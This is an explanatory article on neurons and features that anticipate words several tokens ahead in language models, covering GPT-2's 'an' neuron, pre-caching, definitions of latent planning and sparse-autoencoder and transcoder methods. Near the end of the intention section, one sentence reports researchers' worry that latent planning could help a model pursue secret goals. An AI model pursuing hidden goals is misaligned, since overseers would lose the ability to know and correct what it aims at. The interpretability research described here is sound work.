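# Neurons that anticipate a word several tokens before a language model produces it

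## Neurons that predict the next word, and the proposal to look further ahead

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often including the space before it, so " an" and "an" are different tokens. The model takes in the text so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each step fixes only the next token. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of such networks, have nonetheless asked whether some of the model's internal activity represents a word several tokens before it appears, and whether a single neuron could do so.

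The question about neurons goes back to early 2023, when Miller and Neo (2023), in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, described a neuron whose activity raises the probability of the word "an". A reader of their post suggested looking for neurons that become active two or three tokens before the word they predict.

### From a token to a prediction

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, like most language models since. A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector is the starting value of a running sum at the token's position, called the residual stream. Each layer adds the output of several attention heads to the sum, then the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

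Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. At position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. Its output is a weighted average of value vectors $v_j$ from those positions:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. Position $i$ cannot attend to later positions, so information flows only forward through the text.

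The MLP works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons. Each neuron has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, and it does one small job:

$$a_n = \sigma\left(w^{\text{in}}_n \cdot \mathrm{norm}(x)\right), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a_n\, w^{\text{out}}_n$$

The neuron compares its input weights with the normalised residual stream $x$ and passes the result through a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to get its activation $a_n$, a single number. It then adds its output weights, multiplied by $a_n$, to the residual stream.

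The unembedding follows the last layer. The model normalises the final residual vector again and takes its dot product with each token's output vector. Each dot product is that token's logit, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 1.5 higher than another's is about four and a half times as likely.

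Two techniques recur in this work. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020, applies the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as though the remaining layers did not exist. It reveals which token the sum favours at that depth, but not what later layers do with it. Activation patching tests causes. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" prompt and stores an activation, runs it again on a "corrupted" prompt that leads to a different answer, and overwrites the corresponding activation in the second run with the stored one. If $\Delta$ is the logit difference between the two answers, the effect of the patch is

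$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means the patch restored the clean answer's full advantage, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative value means it reduced that advantage further.

### The "an" neuron

Miller and Neo began their work at a 48-hour hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted a prompt on which GPT-2 would predict "an", but had trouble finding one with the smallest version of the model, so they moved to GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters and 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. The prompt that worked was "I climbed up the pear tree and picked a pear ...", after which the model gave "an" a probability of 64%. Without the first sentence, the model gave higher probability to other continuations, such as "picked up". For the corrupted prompt, they changed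 "apple" to "lemon", which made "a" the top prediction.

Using the logit lens, Miller and Neo found that "a" rose relative to "an" through about the first thirty layers, and that "an" then jumped after the MLP in layer 31. They guessed that the earlier layers mostly work out that an indefinite article is due, and that "a" gains because it is more common. When they patched whole MLP layers, layer 31 stood out again, along with layer 0, which matters for nearly everything GPT-2 does. Restoring layer 31's MLP recovered 49% of the logit difference. They then patched that layer's neurons one at a time, and neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, so the rest of the layer made no net useful contribution on this prompt. They were not certain why patching recovered only half the difference when the logit lens made layer 31 look responsible for the whole switch. One possibility they raised was that the MLP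 in layer 33 adds support for "a" in the corrupted run regardless of what happens in layer 31.

A result from one pair of prompts about fruit trees could easily be a fluke, as Miller and Neo acknowledged when a reader asked. They ran a broader check on about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection. The higher the activation of neuron 892, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at high activations it always was. They could also see why it had been difficult to find prompts that made the model predict "an". The word occurred about 12,000 times in the text, but it was the model's top prediction only 1,500 times.

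The neuron's weights suggest a simple mechanism. Miller and Neo took the dot product of its output weights with the embedding of every token, a quantity they called congruence, and found that "an" scored much higher than ordinary words such as "any" and "had". Whenever the neuron is active, it adds something close to the embedding of "an" to the residual stream, and the unembedding turns that into a higher logit for "an". They also searched in reverse, starting from the weights. The neuron most congruent with "though" also predicted "however", so its activity correlated poorly with "though". When they required the neuron and token to be each other's best match by a wide margin, the top five pairs all showed a strong correlation between activation and prediction. A commenter objected that output weights alone can be misleading, since a network can shrink them and enlarge the input weights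 to compensate. Miller and Neo agreed that a measure including the input weights might do better.

### What switches such a neuron on

Miller and Neo looked only briefly at what drives neuron 892. The residual stream began to line up with the neuron's input weights around layer 16, and no single layer stood out as the cause. Neo returned to the problem with Cohen and Barez in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024). They called such neurons "next-token neurons" and asked which attention heads activate them.

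They scored each neuron by its highest congruence with any token and took the top 40 in each of the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, because the best match for most tokens is in the late layers. For each neuron, they collected the 20 prompts, out of 10,000, that activated it most. They measured an attention head's contribution to a neuron as the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's input weights, and called a head active on a prompt when that score was more than two standard deviations above the average head's.

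Different heads activate the same neuron in different contexts. A neuron in layer 31 that predicts "number" is activated by one head in phrases about ranking, such as "peaked at number one", and by another in phrases like "passport number". One head activates an "as" neuron in "as early as" but not in "such as". Each neuron seems to predict one word in response to several contexts, which different heads detect.

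It is less clear how general this is. Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe when each head was active and then predict, from the description alone, the head's behaviour on new prompts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with about 0.5 for guessing and 0.558 for a control set of random late neurons. The difference is small but statistically significant. Switching off a head lowered the probability of the word more on prompts where the head was active, which is better evidence for the mechanism. The drop was also slight, perhaps because other heads do the same work or take over when one is switched off.

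Neurons can also act on a group of words at once. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron that lowers the probability of years, meaning every whole number from 1700 to 2050. Several attention heads together can also give a neuron a summary of the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Such a neuron would presumably be active long before the word "colour" appears in a British text, even though it isn't specific to that word. Anyone searching for neurons that are active early will find many like it.

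### An article depends on a word not yet written

All the neurons above act on the next token, but "an" is an unusual case. In *We Discovered An Neuron*, the abstract of the hackathon entry, clementneo points out that the model predicts one token at a time, yet the choice of article depends on the word that follows. To write "an" rather than "a" after "picked", the network needs some information about "apple", or at least about how the next word sounds, one step before it writes that word.

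The apple prompt doesn't show whether the network specifically expects "apple" to come next or has learned that articles tend to agree with a noun mentioned a few words earlier. Neuron 892 would behave the same way in both cases. The word "apple" already appears in the prompt, and the patching results suggest that attention in layer 26 brings information about it to the position of "picked".

More recent evidence favours an expectation about the coming word. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three small chat models: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-3-1b. They first found a direction in the token embeddings that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. They fitted it on words whose spelling and sound agree, and tested it on exceptions like "hour" and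 "university". It classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama, 39 of 41 in Qwen and 49 of 50 in Gemma. Next they fitted a linear map from the model's internal state just before the article to its state one position later, where it predicts the word after the article. In late layers, the map's five most likely words included the actual word about 90% of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen positions. Finally, they used the map to translate the sound direction back to the position before the article, and shifted the internal state there along the resulting direction. This switched the article between "a" and "an" in roughly 84 to 90% of cases at the best layers.

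These numbers come from favourable examples, since Kim and Lee kept only occurrences where the model's top guess was right for both the article and the word after it. The flips were changes of article, which suggests that the model uses the sound of an expected word to choose the article, but the intervention did not test whether this expectation also leads the model to produce that word. The analysis is of activation vectors, so it does not identify any neuron.

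Results also differ somewhat for smaller models. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), small models fail to plan ahead on simple tasks with "a" and "an", even though they often complete the sentence correctly once the prompt supplies the right article. Yet Kim and Lee's models, which have one to three billion parameters, seem to do some forecasting. Part of the difference may come from the selection of easy examples, and part may come from the standard for "planning", which is stricter than the one for forecasting.

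### The suggestion to look two or three steps back

The reader who replied to Miller and Neo first noted that GPT-2's " an" token has a space before it and none after, so it can in principle begin a longer word, as in "an" plus "tagonist". An "an" neuron is therefore not quite a neuron for the article. The reader then proposed looking for neurons that tend to fire two or three tokens ahead of a particular word, suggesting that such activity could amount to an "intent for the token to show up eventually".

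The commenter suggested calling them "Wernicke neurons", after the brain region traditionally associated with the meaning of language, and expected them to relate visibly to what a speaker is trying to convey. Several keywords would be competing at any time to be produced next, and perhaps some counterpart of Broca's area, the region associated with producing speech, would determine which came first. The brain analogy is loose, but the commenter makes a definite prediction about timing and a second, much stronger claim about what the early activity means.

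Timing alone is too easy a test of whether a neuron anticipates a word. In "picked an apple", neuron 892, the "an" neuron, is active at "picked", two tokens before "apple". It will also be active two tokens before "egg", "hour" and any other word that follows "an". A program that used a large text to list neurons active two tokens before "apple" would probably include this one, even though it has no particular connection with apples.

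The neuron still makes "apple" more likely, because it raises the chance that the model writes "an", which is far more likely to be followed by "apple" than by "lemon". An early activation can therefore affect a later word without representing it.

### How an activation reaches a later word

Suppose a unit is active at position $i$ and the word of interest appears $k$ tokens later, at position $i+k$. Here $k$ is the lead. A next-word neuron has a lead of 1, and the comment concerns leads of 2 or 3. The transformer architecture allows two routes by which the activation could affect the word.

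One way an activation can affect later tokens is through the text. It changes which token the model writes at $i+1$, that token becomes part of the input, and the model predicts every later token from a different text. This is how the "an" neuron affects "apple".

The other route runs through attention. The keys and values computed from the residual stream at position $i$ stay available, and attention heads at later positions can read them. Information can travel this way even if it doesn't change the token at $i+1$. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) state formally that, apart from the token just read, the computation at a position depends on the past only through earlier hidden states, which it can access only through attention.

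A neuron's output enters the residual stream after the attention heads of its own layer have finished, so only heads in higher layers can read it from a later position. For neuron 892 in layer 31, those are the heads in layers 32 to 35. No heads can read the output of a neuron in layer 35, the last layer, so it can influence later words only by changing the next token. Congruence with the vocabulary is highest in late layers, so a search that ranks neurons by their output weights, as Miller and Neo's did, concentrates on the layers with the fewest heads above them to carry a neuron's output to later positions.

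Holding the text fixed separates the routes. If a researcher switches a unit off at position $i$ but feeds the model the same tokens afterwards, any change in the predictions after the next one must have passed through attention. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, did this in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, for sparse features, which are directions in activation space that an auxiliary model picks out. For each feature they computed

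$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j > i+1} D_j}{D_{i+1}}$$

where $D_j$ measures how much the prediction for token $j$ changes when the feature is removed. A high $Q$ marks a feature whose effect falls mostly on later predictions. Features with extreme values, high or low, were disproportionately related to code and other formal text.

Another question is whether training encourages a model to prepare for later words. Wu and colleagues distinguish "pre-caching", where the model computes something of no use for the next token because it will help later, from "breadcrumbs", where the features that help now happen to help later as well. They trained models with a modified procedure that removes the incentive to pre-cache. On an artificial task that required preparation, these models did very badly. On ordinary text, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 3.40 instead of 3.28, a small increase given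 that a model that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size. Rofin and colleagues found a much wider gap when they trained tiny models on children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53, so the answer evidently depends a good deal on the model and the text.

Rofin and colleagues then checked whether the features with high $Q$ were the ones that best predicted words up to five tokens further on, and found a negative correlation. Features that helped to predict distant words tended to be those that acted on the next token, which they consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They studied only one fairly small model, and a few exceptional units of the kind the commenter had in mind could still exist. But the result suggests that a search for early activity will mostly find units that act on the next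 token.

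## What would count as an intention to produce a word

The commenter's phrase, an "intent for the token to show up eventually", could mean several things, some much harder to establish than others. Take a model that has read "Someone who handles financial records is" and goes on to write "an accountant". Suppose some unit inside it is active at "is", two tokens before "accountant". Four claims might be true of that unit, each stronger than the one before:

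1. An observer could predict "accountant" from the unit's activity.
2. The activity represents "accountant", and not just something that often precedes it.
3. This representation causes the model to write "accountant" later. This is forward planning.
4. The same representation also causes the model to write "an", which suits the word to come. This is backward planning.

Prediction is an easy test to pass. The model computes every activation at position $i$ from the text up to that point, so an activation can't hold information about a later word that the text lacks. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another,

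$$I(w_{i+k};\, a_i \mid x_{\le i}) = 0$$

where $w_{i+k}$ is the later word, $a_i$ the activation and $x_{\le i}$ the text so far. To be interesting, the activation has to beat some simpler predictor that sees the same text, such as a table of common word sequences. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read something off a model's activations. As Wu and colleagues point out, a probe can exaggerate what a model has worked out, because the probe may learn to do the task itself.

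Deciding when activity represents a word is harder. Researchers mostly look at which tokens a unit promotes and which texts activate it. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen count a sparse feature as relevant to planning "accountant" if it raises the logit of that word or of its beginning, or if the word appears in five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. The "an" neuron would fail this test for "apple", even though it makes "apple" more likely.

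### Two definitions of planning

Hanna and Ameisen say a model is doing latent planning only if it meets two causal conditions. Given an input of length $n$, the model plans forward if it has a representation of a token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at position $n+k$, with $k>1$. It plans backward if the representation also causes it to write a context that "licenses" $t$, meaning one in which $t$ fits.

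Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, use the same two terms more loosely. For them, forward planning is the creation of early representations that encode properties of later "goal tokens", and backward planning is the use of those representations in generating the tokens in between. Causation enters with a further notion, "successful" planning. There the early representation must affect whether the model produces the goal tokens, and the words in between must make those tokens more likely. If $c$ is the stretch of text that the model writes with the plan and $c'$ the stretch it writes without it, the requirement on the words in between amounts to

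$$P(t \mid x, c) > P(t \mid x, c')$$

where $x$ is the prompt.

So a representation that plays no part in producing the later word could count as forward planning for Maar and colleagues, but not for Hanna and Ameisen. Maar and colleagues' "properties of goal tokens" can also be as broad as a rhyme sound, while Hanna and Ameisen's definition requires a specific token or concept, although in practice they study rhyme sounds too. "Licensing" a word is more demanding than raising its probability, because a context can make a word a little more likely while suiting many other words equally well. Hanna and Ameisen admit that licensing is hard to quantify.

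The causal version of forward planning is more useful for the commenter's proposal, because the looser version would include any unit that encodes a property of a later word. For example, a unit that encodes whether a text is British would count when the later word is "colour", since that is a British spelling.

### Words that are decodable but not planned

Hanna and Ameisen argue that much earlier work mistook the ability to decode a later word for evidence of planning. One of their counterexamples is a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose it does this by adding two to the last number in the text. When the model has just read 4, a probe can learn to predict from its activation that 8 will follow 6. A probe could predict almost any number of steps ahead, since 4 determines every later number. But the activation only has to represent 4, or perhaps 6, because the probe can do the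 rest of the arithmetic, and the model computes 8 only once 6 is in the text.

A careless intervention would make counting by twos look like planning. If a researcher alters the activation at 4 so that the model writes 7 instead of 6, the model will then write 9 instead of 8. The intervention has changed the number two steps ahead, but only through the text. If the researcher puts the 6 back, the model writes 8 again.

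Their other example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model could already represent Austin at "Texas", and removing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But the model can predict the word in between, "is", without representing the capital, and would write it even if it represented Houston instead. The representation of Austin has no earlier word to influence, so the example can't reveal backward planning.

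Hanna and Ameisen also found a real case in which a word could be decoded in advance, with little sign that the model had planned it. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. From the activations at the last token of the prompt, a probe could often predict which of four common animals the model was about to mention. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. They then replaced the activations at that token in every layer with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually still mentioned the original one.

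This doesn't quite rule out a plan, since the model could still attend to earlier tokens of the first prompt, which the researchers didn't change. The continuations give a second reason for doubt. One read "a small, curious fox", and many other animals could be small and curious.

### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

Wu and colleagues offer two hypotheses that could explain why a model would compute Austin at "Texas" even if Austin doesn't help it predict the next word, "is". Under the pre-caching hypothesis, training rewarded the model for computing Austin there because a later position would need it. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the computations that best predict the token right after "Texas" also happen to produce information about Austin, which a later position then uses.

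Training could produce either. A transformer uses the same weights $\theta$ at every position, but suppose for a moment that each position $i$ had its own copy $\theta_i$. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve each position's own prediction. The terms with $j>i$ change what the model computes at position $i$ to improve later predictions, and they are the only incentive to pre-cache.

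Myopic training blocks the gradient that would otherwise pass from the loss at one position to the computation of hidden states at earlier positions. Attention heads at position $j$ still read those earlier states as usual. The loss at $j$ can therefore adjust how the model reads them, including the weights that turn them into keys and values, but not how the model computed them. The model still learns to use whatever information the earlier states contain, but it is not trained to put information there for later positions. Wu and colleagues call the resulting increase in loss, compared with an ordinary model, the myopia gap.

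They first tried this on a task designed to require pre-caching. At each position $n$ the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1-z_n)\,x_n$$

The model repeats the current number when the switch is off and must add up the sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number never helps at the current position, but a sensible strategy for a two-layer transformer is still to compute each sine in the first layer as the number arrives, then collect the previous ten in the second. A model that waits until the sum is needed has to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

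The ordinary models learned the sensible strategy, and linear probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer. These models' loss, divided by $p$ to make the settings comparable, was between 0.003 and 0.096. The myopic models' loss on the same scale was between 0.97 and 1.26, and always answering zero would give 1.26. The ordinary model pre-cached even at $p=0.01$, where a given sine has only about a 10% chance of being needed at any of the next ten positions.

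Ordinary text gave a much weaker result. Wu and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens, and the myopic one kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model was better at the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer.

An ordinary model might pre-cache heavily even if it could do nearly as well without it, so a small gap doesn't show how much it pre-caches. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read its past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model and was trained only to predict the next token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. Ordinary training therefore seems to sacrifice very little accuracy on the next token to improve predictions of later ones.

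The wider gap in larger models could partly reflect disruption from a short period of myopic training. Wu and colleagues measured the gap on Pythia models. They had too little data to train the larger ones from scratch, so they fine-tuned the models from existing checkpoints that had gone through ordinary training. The results date from 2024, and even the largest model is small by current standards.

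Later work suggests that the answer depends on what training requires. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimates how much information the computation before an output carries about later outputs. It reports that this information declined steadily with distance on text from a formal grammar but stayed comparatively high on path-finding problems. *LightMTP* (2026) describes models with an extra training objective that makes later tokens easier to decode. Beyond a certain point, this improvement came with lower next-token accuracy, which is the trade-off that pre-caching implies.

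Pre-caching and planning can each occur without the other. In the artificial task, the model pre-caches sines that don't represent any particular output. Conversely, training could produce a feature for "accountant" that makes the model write "an" without any incentive to pre-cache, because the feature helps with the very next token. It would still be a case of backward planning if it also led to "accountant". Rofin and colleagues take the negative correlation they found as evidence against implicit planning, but backward planning over a short lead would also produce features that predict distant words and act mainly on the next token. The correlation is therefore better evidence against pre-caching than against planning.

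### Texts that constrain a later word

In most text, researchers can't tell in advance which word a model should be preparing. They have therefore used texts in which a later word is fairly predictable and some earlier word depends on it. The table lists the main kinds of text and the lead for each, which is the distance from the position where researchers look for the early representation to the later word.

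| Text | Example | What comes in between | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | the article | 2 |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | the verb | 2 |
| Question with a known answer | a question that suggests "whale" or "elephant" | the prompt's answer label, then the article | about 5 from the question mark |
| Rhyming couplet | "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" → "His hunger was like ..." | most of a line | about 7 |
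| Code | a sort by the second item of each tuple, which has index 1 | several tokens of syntax | 11 here, but it varies widely |

The choice between "a" and "an" comes closest to the commenter's two or three tokens, but it carries only one bit of information. It can show that a model expects a word that starts with a vowel sound, but not that it expects "accountant". The model may also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into several tokens. A model that always wrote "a" would be right on 353 of Hanna and Ameisen's 458 items, so only the "an" items are informative. Chinese allows a finer test, because a number and its noun need a measure word between them, and horses take a different one from cows. Hanna and Ameisen tried this with ten sentences, though several measure words may be acceptable in the same place.

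The phrase objection is less plausible for the verb in "there is 1". Small Qwen models write things like "there are 1 dog", so they can evidently do the subtraction by the time they reach the number, but they don't use the result to choose the earlier verb. A model that gets the verb right could still have chosen it without representing the exact answer, since every number above one takes "are".

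It isn't safe to infer that a model planned a number from an intervention that changes both the number and the verb before it. Hanna and Ameisen found that the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models tend to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is", so the verb alone could account for the number. Maar and colleagues got a different result in a small experiment with Gemma3 27B. Just adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", but altering the activation at the question mark sometimes did.

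A question with a known answer allows more tokens between the plan and the planned word, but the prompt supplies most of those tokens, and the model can usually adapt only the article to the answer. Planning to say "whale" also differs little from having understood a question about whales. Maar and colleagues partly avoid this problem with neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which either "whale" or "elephant" could answer.

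Rhyming couplets offer the best chance of seeing backward planning over more than one word, because the model has a whole line in which to prepare the rhyme. But a good couplet doesn't prove that the model planned it, since the model can also write a line that suits the topic and look for a rhyme only at the end. The rhyme sound is also already in the prompt, so activity at the end of the first line may just represent the word the model has read. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore separates representations that are merely compatible with planning, which a probe can detect, from sites that patching shows to have a causal role. Even a site with a causal role may represent a sound rather than a specific word. Maar and colleagues had less success pushing models towards "night" over "light" than switching them from one rhyme sound to another.

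In code, tests can check whether an intervention broke the program, and a feature sometimes promotes a token long before it appears. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) examines an exercise in which a feature active at "find" in the instructions promoted the digit "2", which appeared in a formula more than 160 tokens later. But digits and keywords recur constantly in code, so it is hard to tie early activity to one later occurrence. If the later token is already in the prompt, the model may just be attending to it. Nainani and colleagues label such cases "can't say", as they do cases where suppressing a feature produces nonsense.

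### What "intention" adds

A person who intends to say something chooses words that lead up to it. Forward planning doesn't require this, because a representation of Austin can cause the model to write "Austin" without affecting any of the words before it. Backward planning, in which the representation does affect those words, comes much closer, and it's probably the least we should expect before using the commenter's word "intent".

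People who intend to say something also tend to persist, finding another way to the word if they are interrupted. Neither definition of planning requires this, and the evidence on it is mixed. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, the best models still went on to the intended noun in 30 to 40% of cases, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a strong plan. But the description of the accountant was still in the prompt, so the model could have worked out the noun again after reading the article. By contrast, the large Qwen models that wrote "1" after a misplaced "is" dropped the right number to agree with a verb they hadn't generated.

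Hanna and Ameisen's planning features don't look like the units dedicated to intending a word that the commenter also seems to have imagined. A feature for "accountant" seems to represent the word in general, not only when the model is planning. If so, its activity amounts to something like an intention only at positions where later computations use it to produce the word and choose the words leading up to it. A search that looks only at what activates a unit would miss that use.

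Evidence that a model plans a word doesn't establish some things that usually accompany human intention. A model can represent "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time as possible endings, whereas a person who intends to end a line with one normally doesn't also intend to end it with the other. A representation's causal role in producing a word doesn't imply awareness either. Wu and colleagues put "deliberately" and "unintentionally" in quotation marks when they describe what a model computes, and their definitions don't depend on either word. Planning a noun two tokens ahead is also weak evidence of any aim that lasts beyond the sentence. Hanna and Ameisen worry that latent planning could help a model pursue secret goals, but they observed little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters.

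## What to search: neurons, sparse features or whole activation vectors

The commenter asked about neurons, but the planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 are sparse features, and a probe usually reads a whole activation vector. The choice of unit determines how much work a search takes and which signals it is likely to miss.

Neurons take the least work to search, because the model already contains them. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304, and running it once over a text gives every neuron's activation at every token. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that contributes to the answer of an addition problem almost only when the sum ends in 1. A language model wrote a description of this neuron from texts that activate it. The description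 mentions the word "and" before lists but doesn't mention sums.

### Superposition

The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose an activation vector $x$ is a sum of $m$ features, each with a strength $f_j$ and a direction $v_j$ of length 1. In $d$ dimensions at most $d$ directions can be perpendicular to each other. If $m$ is larger than $d$, reading off a feature with a dot product picks up some of the others:

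$$v_j \cdot x = f_j + \sum_{k \ne j} f_k\,(v_j \cdot v_k)$$

The sum on the right is interference. It stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active at once, so a network can store many rare features with little interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks and showed that a network can also compute with features stored this way.

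Because of superposition, a feature in an MLP's hidden layer can be spread across many neurons, each of which can also take part in many other features. The signal for an upcoming "rabbit" might then be slightly higher activation in several hundred neurons, none of which would stand out when examined individually.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. Researchers freeze the language model, collect activation vectors $h$ from one layer, and train a small network to rebuild each vector from a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the encoder and decoder as

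$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = g(W_d z + b_d)$$

Here $f$ is a nonlinear function, often one that sets negative values to zero, and $g$ usually leaves its input unchanged. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one sparse feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is its direction. A common training loss is $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term penalises activity. Training needs no labels. It also takes orders of magnitude less compute than training the language model, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Searching the whole model takes one autoencoder per layer.

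An autoencoder's features describe what a layer contains, but not how the MLP computed it. Each feature typically combines a great many neurons, and each of those has its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this with transcoders, which read the MLP's input $x$ and try to reproduce its output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat y - \mathrm{MLP}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

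A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP with fewer units active at a time. Researchers can trace how its features affect one another partly by examining its weights, which are the same for every text. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as autoencoders.

A cross-layer transcoder extends this to all layers at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

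$$\hat y^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{(\ell')}$$

*Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced a method for tracing a model's computations with these features, and Anthropic used it to study rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The extra decoders take a lot of compute. For the 18-layer model in that paper, the formula gives 171 decoder matrices, compared with 18 for ordinary transcoders.

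Researchers without the resources to train these tools have to use ones that others have released. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists open cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and a Gemma model, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes training them for GPT-2 Small on 100 million tokens. These models are all small, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that few open transcoders exist for larger ones, where planning should be easier to find.

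All these tools also leave something out. Goodfire distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the transcoders' imperfect outputs in place of the MLPs' outputs, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction error back. The local version matches the original model on the text being studied, but nobody has interpreted the error. This could matter a lot for anticipation. The training loss depends mostly on the large parts of a vector, so a faint signal that only a later position uses might end up in the error while barely raising the loss. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) raises a related worry, that circuits in a learned set of features may partly reflect the abstraction the researchers chose.

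### Directions in the whole vector

A linear probe avoids training a dictionary of features. *Where's the Plan?* fitted one for each layer and lead, using the model's continuations of only 1,000 text samples. A probe may also work better than sparse features when the researcher already has a word in mind, since Arora and colleagues note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse features. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody knew to look for, such as a word the researcher hadn't thought to test.

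The probe gives a direction $w$ but doesn't show which units produced the information. Since the residual stream is a sum, one can at least split the probe's score into contributions:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot e + \sum_{h} w \cdot o_h + \sum_{n} a_n\,(w \cdot w^{\text{out}}_n)$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding, $o_h$ the output of attention head $h$, and the last sum runs over the neurons in the layers so far. Ranking neurons by the last term would produce a list of candidates. It would be a rough one, because large contributions of opposite sign can cancel, and a head may have copied the information from a position where other neurons computed it.

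### Neurons classed by their effect on the output

Before most of the work on planning, researchers had sorted some neurons by their effect on the next prediction. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed in their random starting weights. Across 100 million tokens, the researchers looked for neurons that were active on the same inputs in every copy, beyond what a random rotation of the neurons would produce. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed their threshold. The share was about the same for a small Pythia model and 4.2% for GPT-2 Small.

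They then estimated each neuron's effect on every token's logit from its output weights, much as Miller and Neo had done. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves the rest almost unchanged, while a suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers belonged to one of these two groups or to a third, whose neurons raise the logits of part of the vocabulary and lower the rest. Prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons abruptly outnumbered them at the very end. The pattern was largely the same in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

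Suppression neurons could mislead a search based on timing. They were far more active when the next token belonged to the set of tokens they suppress, presumably because they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. A neuron whose activity correlates with a word may therefore be making that word less likely.

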